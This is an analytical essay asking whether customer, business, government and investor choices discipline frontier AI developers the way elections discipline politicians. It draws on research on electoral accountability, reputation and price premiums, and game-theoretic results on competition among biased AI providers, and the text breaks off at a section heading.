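# Whether markets discipline AI developers as elections discipline politicians

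## How voters discipline politicians, and how the comparison fits a market

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They decide how long to test a model before release, which requests it should refuse and how much to spend on safety research. Some laws constrain these decisions but leave much to the companies' discretion. A familiar argument is that the market constrains how they use it, because a careless developer loses customers, contracts and funding, much as a politician who governs badly loses office.

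The argument treats a developer as accountable to its buyers and backers. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter that first appeared in 1999, Fearon (2012) sets two conditions for calling A accountable to B. People understand A to have an obligation to act in some way on B's behalf, and formal or informal rules give B the power to reward or punish A. Elected politicians meet both conditions. An AI developer meets the power condition, since its customers can stop paying, but meets the obligation condition only in part. It owes customers the service they paid for, and its directors owe duties to its shareholders. Much of the difficulty with the comparison arises because nobody has hired the developer to look after the public.

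### Sanctioning and selection

The power to replace someone can work in two ways. *Sanctioning* makes an agent behave well now by threatening to drop them later for bad behaviour. A cleaner who would rather skip the skirting boards scrubs them anyway, because the household could hire someone else next month. *Selection* keeps good types of agent and drops bad ones, whether or not the threat changes how they behave. A patient who tries three dentists and stays with the careful one ends up with a better dentist, even though none of the three changed how they work.

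Sanctioning, if it works, makes even an AI developer with no interest in safety more careful. If only selection works, customers gradually move to developers that were already careful, and the others lose business without changing their behaviour.

Elections seem both to sanction bad politicians and to select better ones. Using audits of Brazilian local governments, Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than mayors who could not. That looks like sanctioning, but mayors in their last term have already won reelection, so a simple comparison of the two groups can mix the effects of sanctioning and selection.

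Term limits for US governors allow sanctioning and selection to be separated more sharply. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, first published in 2011, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2023) drew on the fact that some states have limited governors to one term, some to two, and some not at all. Their first comparison is between first-term governors who can run again and first-term governors who cannot. Both groups have been through the same number of elections, so any gap in performance comes from the incentive to win another, which is sanctioning. The second comparison is between first-term and second-term governors who cannot run again. Neither group has an election left to win, but voters have had a chance to throw out the second-term governors, so a gap here reflects selection, along with some extra experience in the job. Alt and colleagues found higher economic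 growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs under governors who could run again in the first comparison, and under second-term governors in the second. The two effects were of similar size.

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, estimated that sanctioning accounts for about two-thirds of what voters gain when a state allows governors two terms instead of one, and selection for the rest. They estimated that 52 percent of governors work hard regardless of incentives, and that the chance of a second term leads 27 percent of the others to work hard in their first. Sanctioning also reduces the selection effect by about 30 percent, because voters can't distinguish a lazy governor who works hard to win a second term from a diligent one.

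Aruoba and colleagues measured governors' performance by job approval ratings, which they argue capture voters' welfare more fully than any single policy outcome does. That may be so, but a governor can also earn high ratings by pandering, which means doing what voters approve of while knowing that it does not serve them.

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) presents a theoretical model of how far selection can go when sanctioning fails, with an odd result. If politicians are patient, good conduct takes little effort and performance reveals it clearly, voters can get even opportunists to work steadily. But voters can also get stuck in a pattern where they throw out incumbents with good records and opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. When conditions are too unfavorable to keep opportunists working, voters always eventually end up with a good politician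 whom they keep.

This result should reassure AI customers only if the model's assumptions hold in their market. In the model, each replacement is newly drawn from a pool in which some politicians always work hard, and a politician who loses office never returns. Kartik and colleagues point out that models of competing firms work differently, because a customer who leaves one firm goes to a rival with its own history. Buyers of frontier AI choose among a handful of companies, and it is hard to know whether any of them would stay careful without outside pressure.

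### Exit, voice and the market's voters

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline: *exit*, which is leaving, and *voice*, which is complaining from within. He criticised economists for studying the customers who left and assuming that the rest stayed quietly loyal, when people often have both options. Parents unhappy with a public school can move their child to a private one or go to the school board, and car buyers can switch makes or campaign for safer cars. An organisation can easily count the people who leave, but it learns little about why they left. People who complain identify the fault, but they may be easy to ignore. People who leave also usually stop complaining, so an organisation can lose the customers who would have pushed hardest for improvement.

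A vote against an incumbent only partly resembles a customer's decision to cancel. If the incumbent loses, the voter stays in the country and gets a new government. A customer who cancels can switch to a new supplier, but the old company keeps operating on revenue from its remaining customers.

This market has few sellers. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, named six well-funded companies that had driven the US market for large models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI also sells large models, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose products, Corrigan said, rival American ones in performance and beat them on price and accessibility. Most of these companies sell in several ways. They offer chatbots to the public, free or by subscription.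 They sell businesses access to models for use in the businesses' own software, often through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They also take government contracts. Some of the companies therefore supply their rivals, and Corrigan argued that the largest can use their control of computing power, data, models and distribution to decide which newcomers reach buyers.

Four groups play the part of voters, and each has something different to withdraw:

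- Consumers can withdraw a monthly fee or, on a free account, their attention and the data that their use generates.
- Business buyers can withdraw much larger sums. A firm that has built a product on a model can also take its own customers along when it moves.
- Governments can cancel or refuse contracts. Unlike any other buyer they can also write rules, so a government's displeasure reaches further than its spending.
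- Investors can decline to put in more money or sell what they hold. Developers buy computing power well ahead of the revenue it may earn, which makes this a serious threat, and a large investor with a seat on the board has voice as well as exit.

### Where the comparison breaks

The slogan for treating purchases as ballots is "one dollar, one vote". Buchanan (2018), in *Vote et marché*, the French translation of an essay from 1954, called it at best partly apt and warned that it tends to hide differences between voting and the market. The plainest difference is in how much each person counts. Bruno Leoni, an Italian legal philosopher whose text appears in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, compared the case for majority rule, where every voter counts the same, to giving everybody a one-dollar bill so that all have equal purchasing power. Real purchasing power is far from equal.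 A company that spends $2.4 million a year on a model counts as much as 10,000 people who each pay $20 a month. If that company wants fewer refusals and the subscribers want more caution, the developer has no commercial reason to side with the larger group.

Elections and markets also differ in when they punish and how severely. Governors face voters on a fixed date, and between elections voters can do little but complain. Customers can in principle leave on any day, which should make the market's threat more constant. But customers can also *multi-home*, meaning that they use several providers at once, and a firm that is unhappy with one developer may just send it a smaller share of its requests, so the penalty can be partial. A politician with 49 percent of the vote in a two-way race loses the whole office, whereas a developer that loses a tenth of its customers keeps nine-tenths of its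 revenue and can win the lost customers back with its next model.

Customers' departures also do not add up to a common verdict. Fearon observed that accountability gets harder when an agent answers to many principals who do not act together. Voters already have this problem, and customers have it worse because they do not all answer the same question on the same day. One may leave over the price, another because the model refused a harmless request, and a third because of a safety scandal, but the developer sees only a fall in the number of customers.

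Aruoba and colleagues give some idea of how much this kind of noise can weaken discipline. In their model, chance events unrelated to performance also sway elections, on average in the incumbent's favour. Even if voters could observe effort perfectly, only 42 percent of the governors who need an incentive would work hard, whereas all of them would if there were also no chance events. An AI market in which people switch mostly over price and new features, and stay mostly out of habit, would have the same weakness, though we can't assume the effect would be the same size for software companies as for governors.

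Customers can also choose only among the products on offer. Corrigan recalls that AT&T, while it had a telephone monopoly, invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of hurting its existing business. Customers could not punish the company by buying from a competitor. Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same vulnerabilities and blind spots. If all developers share a flaw, customers cannot avoid it by switching, so competition cannot select against it.

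The comparison between markets and elections is weakest for people who are harmed by a product they never bought. Economists call a cost that falls on people who are not party to a sale an *externality*. If a model makes fraud easier, the developer earns revenue from the fraudster, and neither of them bears the victim's loss. Elections have a similar problem, since foreigners, children and future generations cannot vote, but most adults who live under a government's policies can help vote that government out. Someone who is harmed by a chatbot but has never been a customer has no business to withdraw, and can respond only outside the market, by suing, complaining publicly, or voting for politicians who promise regulation.

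### What buyers can judge, and who bears the harm

Even a customer who is free to leave needs a reason to. Buyers learn a product's *experience qualities* by using it, such as how quickly a model answers or, for a programmer, whether its code runs. They cannot judge its *credence qualities* even after use. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash and feels better a week later does not know whether the advice was sound or the rash would have cleared up anyway. How thoroughly a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities is even harder to judge, since a well-tested model and a poorly tested one may behave identically for almost every customer.

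Voters face a milder form of the same difficulty. They do not see a governor's effort, but they do see results that depend partly on it. Kartik and colleagues assume in their model that these results look at least somewhat different when a governor makes an effort than when the governor shirks. That assumption may fail for a credence quality. Customers then cannot reward care or punish its absence unless an outsider, such as an auditor or a journalist, supplies the missing information.

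What customers need to see depends on the type of harm, so calling one developer "safer" than another means little without saying for whom. *User harm* falls on the developer's own customer, as when a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a medicine they need. The market is most likely to discipline developers for this type of harm, because the victim can take their business elsewhere, although a victim who never connects the harm with the advice will not leave. *Third-party harm* falls on outsiders, as when a swindler uses a model to write convincing messages to pensioners. The paying customer is then the swindler, who is satisfied with the product. *Catastrophic harm* falls on society as a whole, as when a model helps someone make and release a pathogen. Customers would be among the victims, but each bears only a tiny part of the risk that a careless developer creates, and cancelling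 their accounts afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

Four views of the AI market start from these facts but reach different conclusions. The first is that reputation is valuable enough to keep developers careful. The second is that competition can serve users even when every provider is biased, as long as the biases differ. The third is that markets reward flattery, because users prefer models that please them. The fourth is that competition rewards speed, because developers that stop to test lose ground to those that don't. The views differ on what customers can see before and after they choose, what users reward when choosing, how easily they can leave, and whether large buyers and investors want safety or something else. They also imply different winners, so looking at which developers have gained ground helps test them.

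## The case that reputation and repeat business keep developers careful

A firm that wants repeat business has a reason not to cheat its customers. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how strong that reason must be to keep a firm honest. People who expect the market to keep AI developers careful rely on much the same reasoning.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court will enforce. They assumed that managers want only money, so firms in their model behave well only to avoid sanctions. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but they discover it in use and tell one another at no cost. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all of them from the next period on.

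Even the threat of losing customers can fail to keep a firm honest. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, the firm earns nothing extra by keeping its customers, so it can gain by passing off a low-quality product as a good one. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. Klein and Leffler concluded that a firm stays honest only if it earns a continuing profit above the costs it could recover by quitting, and that profit, discounted to today, is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. They compared the extra that consumers pay to "protection money".

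*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) reached a similar result for a seller who builds a reputation and then cuts quality before buyers notice. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains a formula for the premium, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a good product costs 80 to make, a shoddy one costs 50, and the interest rate is 10 percent per period. At a price of 83, an honest seller earns 3 now and 3 in every later period, which is worth 33 today. A cheat who sells the shoddy product once at 83 and then closes down also earns 33. At any lower price cheating pays better, so the premium has to be at least 3, which is the interest rate times the 30 saved by cheating.

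### The discipline condition

In both models, every buyer eventually finds out and leaves. AI customers may do neither, so the simplified version of the argument below lets both vary. Its formula does not come from either paper.

Suppose a careful developer earns profit m per period and has a discount rate of r, so that a dollar next period is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today. Cutting a corner, such as skipping a round of testing, adds g to that period's profit. Each time the developer does it, customers find out with probability q. If they do, a share s of them leaves for good, profit falls by the same share, and the developer cuts no more corners.

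1. Call today's value of all future profit V. One period from now, a careful developer will have m in hand and the same stream still ahead of it, so V = (m + V)/(1 + r). Solving for V gives m/r.
2. A developer that customers catch loses the share s of this, or s·m/r.
3. Customers catch it only with probability q, so the expected loss is q·s·m/r.
4. Cutting the corner brings in g right away. It does not pay if g ≤ q·s·m/r.

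This compares cutting corners for one period with not cutting them at all. But a developer that isn't caught faces the same gain and the same expected loss in the next period, so if cutting corners once is unprofitable, continuing until caught is unprofitable too.

Suppose m = 10 and r = 0.1, so future profit is worth 100. If customers always find out and all of them leave, q and s are both 1, and the threat of losing them deters carelessness that would gain the developer up to 100, or ten periods' profit. If customers find out one time in five and only 5 percent of them leave, the limit falls to 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1, or a tenth of one period's profit, even though the developer's future business is worth just as much.

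Shapiro showed that poor detection has the same effect as impatience. If buyers notice true quality only one time in five, a discount rate of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 0.5, which matches dividing r by q in the condition above. Delay has a similar effect, so if buyers take five periods to learn about quality, r is in effect multiplied by roughly five. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

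Shapiro found that reputation disciplines sellers better when purchases are frequent. AI customers typically pay by the month or by the request, whereas someone who buys a bad washing machine may not buy another for ten years. Klein and Leffler noted that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose. If profit in the example grew by 5 percent a period, future profits would be worth about 200 instead of 100.

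This might apply to a real company such as Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, while it lost $8 billion on its operations. If it lost customers, it would therefore mostly lose profit it had yet to make. Nearly a quarter of the revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts. If those two left after a scandal, s would be close to 0.25, treating revenue as a stand-in for profit. With q at 0.2, the limit in the example would then rise from 1 to 5.

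Spending that a firm cannot recover also gives it a reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler argued that advertising and expensive shop signs have this effect because they become worthless if customers leave. Specialised equipment and long contracts with suppliers can have the same effect. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips in the coming years, and whatever part of that it could not resell or cancel would give it a similar reason to be careful. However, a rival short of computing power might buy the chips, which would weaken their effect.

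Klein and Leffler also identified situations in which the threat of losing future sales fails. If everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, it will cheat in its last period because it has no later sales to protect. Buyers expect this and won't pay for quality in that period, so the firm has nothing to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date can prevent this. A developer close to bankruptcy, or one that expects a single breakthrough to decide the contest, has less reason to care about next year's customers.

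Buyers also have to know whose product failed them. Klein and Leffler pointed out that if they don't, all firms in the industry share the lost sales. Someone who gets bad advice from an app may not know which developer's model it uses, and may just trust all AI less.

### Selection without threats

Reputation can also work by selection. Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) models markets in which consumers judge quality imperfectly even after use. Good firms still end up with more customers, because fewer people leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new customers. But this requires buyers to be right somewhat more often than chance, and they may not be for a pure credence quality, which buyers cannot assess even after use.

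How fast buyers learn also matters. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. Sellers who set their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed.

### The "race to the top"

The best-known version of this argument in AI comes from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, partly out of concern about safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. But it also said that developers may invest more in safety research if that research makes models more valuable to users.

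Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "race to the top". As he described it in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Anthropic competes in the market but also binds itself through a Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time included a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until its safety measures were strong enough. Amodei hoped this would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies by the time of the profile.

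The strategy combines selection with sanctioning. Anthropic was cautious before it had much business to protect. It finished training the first Claude in 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME judged that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Selection occurs if customers come to prefer Anthropic because it is careful, and sanctioning occurs if OpenAI and Google then adopt safeguards to avoid losing customers to it. Anthropic needs the sanctioning to work because its stated aim is to make the whole industry safer.

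The rivals' policies fit this account, but fear of losing customers may not have produced them. Senators were already hearing testimony about catastrophic AI risks in July 2023, so the companies also had political reasons to publish such policies.

It is also unclear how much more cautious than its rivals Anthropic is willing to be. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi read the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public and concluded that the company would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. That may be sensible, since a company that slows down alone might lose customers to a less careful one. But it suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect customers to reward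 it for slowing down alone.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei again described a race to the top and promised that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure*. This promise is in tension with the argument that reputation and repeat business keep developers careful, because if business pressure reliably pushed developers toward safety, they would have little need to resist it.

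### Whether businesses pay for reliability

The commercial part of the argument is that businesses want what safety research produces. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were companies that cared a lot about a model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said at Stanford that "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, 2026).

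Dario Amodei also thinks that business customers give a developer better incentives than consumers do. In an interview for Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025), he argued that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards them for making products addictive. Gomez reports in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* that in November 2026 he told investors Anthropic had "deliberately" chosen business customers because they suited its focus on safety. But he had told Kahn that the founders started with no idea how they would make money. Both can be true if Anthropic chose business customers later, but that would mean it discovered the fit between safety and sales after it was founded.

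Kahn's reporting contains some evidence that buyers act on safety. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it toward a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Many businesses also thought Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A bank has a selfish reason to care about this even when the victim would be a stranger, since it doesn't want a chatbot with its name on it in the news for helping a terrorist. Harm to third parties can therefore matter to a developer's customers, as long as it would embarrass them.

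But Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially coding. The design company Figma chose it for the code it writes, and Microsoft for how it handles spreadsheets and presentations. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head for the Americas, said customers want a reliable model, meaning one that rarely makes things up and does what they ask. These are mostly experience qualities, which customers can judge by using the product, unlike the thoroughness of a developer's safety testing.

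Kahn reported that rivals' models were much cheaper than Claude, and that most businesses were willing at the time to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. Claude's higher price could be the premium that Klein and Leffler thought necessary, and if so, Anthropic would have more to lose by disappointing its customers. But Klein and Leffler warned that buyers can't tell from a high price alone whether the seller is earning a premium or just has high costs.

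### Evidence from other industries

Klein and Leffler cited a 1963 study of business contracts by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, which found that firms very rarely relied on formal contracts or threatened each other with legal penalties. They kept their word mainly to avoid losing future business. Klein and Leffler called this evidence "sketchy", and it concerns firms that know each other and can tell when a delivery is late or faulty. The closest parallel in AI is a large company that checks a model's output every day.

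Franchising shows more concretely how a firm can give its partners something to lose. A franchiser often owns or leases the land and leases it to the franchisee, who pays for the fittings. A franchisee who lets quality slip can lose the lease and the money spent on the building. Klein and Leffler argued that the risk of this loss can replace the price premium entirely. But the arrangement depends on a franchiser who knows enough to spot poor quality and has the power to end the lease. An ordinary subscriber to an AI service lacks both that knowledge and any comparable power over the developer.

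Airlines are a less encouraging case for the hope that firms will compete openly on safety. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert cited in Fortune (2026), the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, which killed 270 people, finally convinced the industry to stop describing itself as "safe", for fear that the word reminds passengers of the danger. Passengers may still avoid an airline after a crash, though Winn's account doesn't measure how many do. But if sellers prefer not to mention safety, buyers have less information when they choose.

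Shapiro's model suggests that minimum standards can make reputation more effective. If the law in the earlier example banned any product that costs less than 70 to make, cheating would save 10 instead of 30, and a premium of 1 would be enough to prevent it. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) similarly proposed combining enforceable standards for every AI company with market rewards for those that exceed them. It argued that voluntary codes are too weak because nobody enforces them and they are only as good as their least careful member.

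### Outsiders, and customers who want the corner cut

Even a developer that meets the discipline condition may be careless about harm to people who are not its customers, because q·s·m/r does not include their losses. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves the developer 2 and loses strangers 500. If all its customers would stay even after finding out, s is zero and the developer gains by skipping the test. This is true whether the strangers lose 5 or 5 million. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company's share filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also warned that people could sue over harm from Anthropic's models, but that threat comes from the courts, not from customers.

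The condition also assumes that customers dislike the corner being cut, but sometimes they would like it. Daniela Amodei admitted at Stanford that it was uncomfortable to tell customers who wanted a new model quickly that they had to wait for necessary security fixes. Suppose a developer skips the wait. Word of its looser policy again gets out one time in five, and when it does, the developer's profit rises permanently by 5 percent. Then s is −0.05, and with the other numbers as before, the limit becomes −1. The developer would come out ahead by skipping the wait even if each skip cost it almost 1.

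## The case that competition can serve users even when every provider is biased

Reputation keeps a developer careful only if customers find out what it did and it has future business to lose. A newer argument applies even without repeat purchases or well-meaning developers. If all providers are biased, but in different directions, each may prefer that users get honest advice rather than a rival's biased advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, if the market meets a certain condition, competition among such providers leaves users about as well off as an unbiased model would.

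The main example is a doctor who chooses treatments using AI models, each made or sponsored by a different drug company. The companies want patients to do well, but each also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. She can't fully trust any of them. But because one company's gain in sales is another's loss, their biases cancel out on average.

### The market condition

The paper describes how good an outcome is for someone by a *utility*, a number between 0 and 1. It depends on the action a that the user takes and on the state of the world y, such as what is wrong with the patient. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility and U₁(a, y), …, Uₖ(a, y) for those of the k providers. The condition holds if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

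|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of what the providers want, plus a constant, is always within ε of what the user wants. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities. The user doesn't have to know the weights or average the models' answers, because the weights only appear in the proof.

The paper gives no numbers for the drug example, so the ones here are made up. Suppose there are two companies, A and B. Half of the patients do better on A's drug and half on B's, and the models can tell which drug suits each patient but the doctor can't. The doctor's utility is 0.6 if she prescribes the right drug and 0.4 if she prescribes the wrong one. Each company's utility is the doctor's utility, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its drug or minus 0.3 if she prescribes its rival's.

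| Better drug | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's utility | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Company A prefers drug A for every patient, and company B prefers drug B for every patient. But the average of their utilities equals the doctor's utility in every row, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

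### Three guarantees

In the paper's setup, providers release their models and the user then decides how to use them. The results apply to every *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no provider would gain by changing its own model while the others keep theirs.

In the simplest version, the user consults all the models before each decision. Suppose a perfectly aligned model, whose provider wants exactly what the user wants, could teach her the best action. Then in any equilibrium among the biased providers, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model.

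In another version, a model only needs to be able to teach her roughly how good each action is. But she must report her beliefs honestly throughout the conversation and choose by *quantal response*, which means picking better actions more often but not always. Her knowledge and the models' must also overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. This guarantee is hard to use in practice because, by the paper's formulas, it could take 60 trillion rounds of conversation to be 90 percent sure of estimates within 0.1, even with only two possible actions. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

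Collina and colleagues' "Best-AI Selection Game" is the version closest to a market. The user evaluates every model to work out how well she would do with each on average, then uses only the best one. An employer does something similar when it signs a contract with one provider after a trial period. The user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, with no further assumptions about what she can learn from it.

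For example, suppose the doctor uses a model from drug company A that always recommends drug A. She gets 0.5 on average, which is no better than guessing, while company A gets 0.8 and company B gets 0.2. Company B can win her over with an honest model, but not with one that always recommends drug B, which would be no better for her. When she switches to the honest model, she gets 0.6. Company B also gets 0.6, because half of her prescriptions are now for its drug. Company A can't win her back, since no model can offer her more than 0.6.

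Subtler biases fail for the same reason. The two companies' utilities always add up to twice the doctor's. If she gets less than 0.6, they get less than 1.2 together, so at least one of them gets less than 0.6 and would gain by offering an honest model. The general proof uses the same argument with the weighted average of the providers' utilities. It switches between that average and the user's utility twice, with an error of up to ε each time, which gives the 2ε.

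This is sanctioning without selection, because company B becomes honest while its motives stay the same. It would rather lose half of the prescriptions than all of them. In the model, providers care about what the user does, whether or not she chose their product. Most AI developers are also paid when users choose their products, but in this example a fee would only give company B another reason to be honest.

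With only one provider, the doctor might gain very little. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a single provider whose user must guess the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The provider knows the answers and wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. She scores at most 1.5 times what she would without the model, and if the answers are independent of one another, she gains nothing.

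Having several biased advisers isn't enough either if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. But suppose each lawyer plans as if nobody else will speak. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants look like the innocent ones, and the judge acquits everyone who looks innocent. She is right two-thirds of the time, the same as if she had convicted everyone.

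### When every provider has the same bias

Now suppose both drug companies also profit from long sessions, perhaps because they show advertisements. Each gains an extra 0.2 from a long session, while the doctor loses 0.05 from the wasted time. Any weighted average of the two companies contains the full extra 0.2. A constant can't remove it, because it appears only in long sessions. The best choice is c = −0.1, which leaves an error of 0.1 for both long and short sessions. So ε is 0.1, and the theorem now guarantees the doctor only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 she could get by guessing.

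She can end up worse off here. If both companies offer honest advice in long sessions, she gets 0.55, each company gets 0.75, and neither has a reason to change. A company that switched to short sessions would win her business but get only 0.6. Because short sessions save her time, she would tolerate the company recommending its own drug somewhat too often, but even the most bias she would accept leaves it with about 0.7.

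Adding more companies like these wouldn't help, but adding one with the opposite interest would. Suppose a third provider has no stake in either drug and loses 0.2 from long sessions because it charges a flat fee and pays for the computing. If we give it a weight of one half and each drug company a quarter, all the biases cancel again.

A fee for being chosen could also solve the problem. If the fee were worth more than 0.15 to the company the doctor picks, the other company would gain by offering short sessions. But this works only because the doctor notices the wasted time and dislikes it. Flattery may be a harder case if all providers profit from it and users enjoy it.

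Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold if all developers try to give users what they want and miss in random directions, since their errors should then average out. But with ten possible actions and ten possible states, the paper's formula requires 415 providers to be 95 percent sure of an ε of 0.1. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is cautious, but the frontier market has only a handful.

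The misses also have to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different providers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging an unlimited number of equally noisy models would still leave 77 percent of a single model's error variance. This evidence concerns factual mistakes by somewhat older models, so it doesn't apply to the drug example, where the companies' interests are opposed. But it makes it hard to rely on random misses cancelling out.

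### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested on three datasets whether averages of biased models come close to what a user wants. For ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate 1,000 actions as an everyday person with common sense would, and treated its ratings as the user's utility. They had GPT-4.1 reword the instructions in 100 ways and treated each version as a biased provider. The best weighted average of all 100 had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version.

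The researchers repeated this with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the user's utility was the average rating real people gave each film. The best weighted average cut the error by about 71 percent, but a simple average did worse than the best single version. If the versions' errors had been random and independent, a simple average should have worked well. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the reworded instructions with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films.

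The third dataset, OpinionQA, has real people's answers to American opinion surveys and answers from nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models generally matched individual respondents better than the best single model did, and adding models usually improved the match.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that it holds for AI companies. In the first two experiments, every "provider" was the same model with different instructions, and none had anything to sell. The experiments also measured average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the error for every action and state. A rare but serious bias might barely change the average.

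Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game with up to six providers, using some invented utilities and some based on MovieLens. Each provider began with the model it would offer without rivals, and the user picked the best one for her. The others then took turns making offers that both they and the user preferred to the current choice, until no provider could. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, going from one provider to two already helped her significantly. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition doesn't always help when the condition fails.

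### Many users, one model

A real provider has many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to this case and finds that the outcome depends heavily on whether providers can offer each user a different model.

One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows why. Two providers know which of 100 options is right for two users. Each user gets 0.9 for picking the right option, 0.05 for giving up and nothing for a wrong guess. The first provider gets 0.25 if the first user picks correctly and 0.75 if the second user gives up, perhaps because it has invested in the first user's business and competes with the second's. The second provider has the opposite interests.

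If everyone must get the same model, both providers can settle on revealing nothing. Both users then give up, and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the answer would inform both users and get only 0.25. With personalised models, however, each provider gains by informing the user it favours. Both users then learn the answer and get 0.9, while each provider gets 0.25 instead of 0.75.

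More generally, Collina and colleagues show that personalised competition lets every user do almost as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know, if two conditions hold. Each provider's utility must split into a separate part for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a non-negative weighting of the providers' parts for that user.

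If everyone gets the same model, the argument needs a stronger condition. Every provider it relies on must itself want some non-negative mix of what its users want. That rules out wanting any user to do badly, so it comes much closer to assuming that providers are well-meaning. In a test of both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the fitting errors were about 30 to 40 percent larger for the stronger condition. A shared model can also leave existing users worse off when new users arrive. In another example, a provider is fully honest with its only user until a second user joins whom it wants to keep uninformed. It then tells neither user anything, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to two-thirds.

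Chatbots that remember their users are closer to the personalised case, while models that anyone can download are the same for everyone. But if your model behaves differently from mine, you can learn less from my experience about whether to trust yours, a drawback of personalisation that the theorem leaves out.

### What the guarantee assumes

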